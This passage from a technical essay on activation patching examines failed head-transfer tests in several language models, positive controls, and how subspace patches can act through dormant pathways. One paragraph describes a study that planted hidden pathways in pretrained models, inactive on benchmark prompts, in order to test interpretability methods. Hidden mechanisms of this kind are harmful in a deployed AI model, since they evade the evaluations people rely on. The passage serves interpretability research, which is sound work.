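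This apparent transfer gives no reason to say that L0H0 carried an addition signal. In the control, the source prompt asked for the same operation as the target and differed only in other respects, yet the source answer still rose by 1.338 nats. Answers with an impossible time or the wrong format also became more likely. L0H0 therefore carried something about the source prompt in general.

Other heads whose own activations repaired the damage at prompt tokens gave even weaker transfers.

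| Head | Task | Damage repaired at prompt tokens | Change in source answer after transfer (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama L0H5 | digits | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama L8H11 | comparison | 0.95 | −0.21 |
| Llama L6H4 | comparison | 1.04 | −0.02 |
| Mistral L25H12 | dates | 1.02 | +0.001 |

Qwen's L23H12 is closer to a dominant head. It accounts for most of the damage from removing the five arithmetic heads. Restoring it at the answer tokens repairs all of the damage it accounts for, while restoring it at the prompt tokens repairs 0.02. Patching the set's activations from another arithmetic prompt lowered accuracy from 96.9% to 88.1%, but leaving L23H12 out of the patch eliminated this drop. The head appears to support producing an answer, whatever the calculation. Ablating it lowered the number of correct answers by 11, or 9.2%, on a larger set of 120 arithmetic problems, and by up to 10% on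 other tasks, mostly clock times.

### How much the failed transfers rule out

The full transfer test, with its matched controls, covers about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. Each task has only 25 questions in fixed templates, and the head results are point estimates without confidence intervals, so a difference as small as the one between 1.209 and 1.338 could be due to chance. The argument doesn't need this difference to be reliable, though, because a head that carried the operation should have clearly beaten the control.

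A failed transfer is informative only if the method can detect a successful one, so Quirke ran two positive controls. The first used a function vector, an average activation from prompts with worked examples of a task. Adding it to Qwen's activations on a prompt that left the task unspecified raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800. But when the prompt asked for the opposite task, the success rate was zero with or without the vector.

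The second control used a small transformer that learned addition and subtraction modulo 10. One of three training runs produced a model with a compact signal for the operation. In that model, adding the difference between the two operations' average activations overrode the request in 94% of cases, compared with 33% for the strongest control. The other two models formed no such signal, so they could not be used to test the method. Both controls changed the residual stream, not a head's output. Neither shows that a head patch could override an explicit request in the larger models, so the negative results don't prove that a transferable signal is absent.

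Some heads in another model do pass such a test. In the vision-language study, query patches usually carried the source prompt's request into a prompt that named a different shape. The experimenters had chosen those heads by how well they transferred information, whereas Quirke chose heads by the damage from removing them. These criteria may select different heads. An operation might also be spread over more heads than the test included, or happen in the MLPs.

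### States that neither run produced

Ablations and patches both put the model into states that it might never reach on its own. A pattern patch does this within a single head by combining clean attention with corrupted values. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many kinds of intervention, including activation patching, often push a model's internal states outside their natural range. Some of these shifts are harmless, but others can activate a pathway that the model doesn't use on ordinary prompts, and the patch can then produce the expected answer by the wrong mechanism.

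Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, demonstrated this for subspace patches, which replace an activation only along chosen directions. To patch along one direction, a unit vector $v$, the experimenter changes the corrupted activation $a^{\mathrm{co}}$ to

$$a^{\mathrm{co}} + \left(v \cdot a^{\mathrm{cl}} - v \cdot a^{\mathrm{co}}\right) v$$

A hypothetical layer has two units. The first is causally disconnected, meaning that no later component reads it, and its value is 1 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one. The second is dormant, meaning that it could change the answer but is 0 on both prompts. Replacing the whole corrupted activation with the clean one turns (−1, 0) into (1, 0), which has no effect on the answer. Patching only along the diagonal, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, gives (0, 1) instead, and the second unit changes the answer.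 This patch uses variation in the disconnected unit to activate the dormant one.

Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 small. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names in the first clause, to try to make the model prefer the wrong name. They used an optimisation method called distributed alignment search to find the direction that worked best.

| Patched at the last token, layer 8 | Reduction in the logit difference |
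|---|---|
| Chosen direction in the MLP | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% |
| Chosen direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the right answer, so the 46.7% effect doesn't reflect what that layer normally contributes. The direction in the residual stream passed the same checks. All information from earlier layers must pass through the residual stream, but it can bypass any one MLP. In GPT-2 XL, some MLP directions also changed which fact the model recalled, even though patching the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect.

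### Replies and further tests

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) contests this interpretation, arguing that such effects can still be meaningful. Whether they are depends partly on the purpose of the experiment. A patch that reliably changes the output through a dormant route is useful to someone who wants to control the model, but it is much weaker evidence about how the model computes its answer on an ordinary prompt.

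Comparing a subspace patch with a whole-activation patch doesn't always reveal the problem. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that in a minimal example from the original work, patching the misleading direction has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole activation. This can happen if a third unit actually carries the information. The whole-activation patch then works through the third unit, while the subspace patch works through the dormant one.

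Liu (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this problem against a known correct answer by planting hidden pathways in pretrained language models. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, so the models behaved as before. Liu then ran distributed alignment search on a task about gender. In the cases where individual units showed the pathways' activity, 81–100% of the method's successes worked mainly through the planted pathways. The method still succeeded when Liu excluded the directions the model really used. The search optimises only for an effect on the output, so it does not favour the model's normal route.

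### From subspaces to whole heads

The worry applies less to a patch that replaces a head's whole output, because the experimenter copies a vector the head produced on a real prompt instead of searching for a direction that works. A sweep does select the best of 144 or 1,024 heads, but that search is much narrower than one over every direction in a layer.

Head outputs also have fewer disconnected directions (ones along which a change doesn't affect the model's output) than the hidden layer of an MLP. In GPT-2 small, an MLP's output matrix maps 3,072 hidden units to 768 numbers, so changes along many directions are lost. A head's output projection maps 64 numbers to 768, which generally loses nothing, though some of what the head writes could still have no effect on later components.

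Patching a whole head still creates a mixture in later layers, which receive that head's clean output and corrupted outputs from all the others. If a later component responds only to this mixture, the head's recovery will include an effect that occurs on neither original prompt. Planted pathways show that this can happen, but not how often it does in an ordinary sweep.

Patching only a few directions of a head's output again raises the worry that the patch works through a dormant pathway. The persuasion study patched three directions of L17H24's output, but a dormant pathway is an unlikely explanation for its result. The head's output varies mostly along those three directions, whereas it would hardly vary along a dormant one, and the experimenters didn't choose the directions for their effect on the answer.

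A pattern patch falls between a whole-output patch and an optimised subspace patch. If it replaces complete attention rows, the weights are positive and sum to one, so the head output is a weighted average of actual value vectors from the corrupted run and can't be larger than the largest of them. If it copies only part of a row without rescaling, this limit is no longer guaranteed.

The mixture can still have unusual content. For L9H9 on the John and Mary prompts, a pattern patch nearly reproduces the head's clean output, so the mixture isn't a problem. In the persuasion study the values differ, and even replaying a recorded pattern in a fresh run combines it with values from another state. An experimenter can compare the patched head output with the head's outputs on many ordinary prompts. If it is far from all of them, the recovery may depend on a state that the model doesn't normally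 reach.
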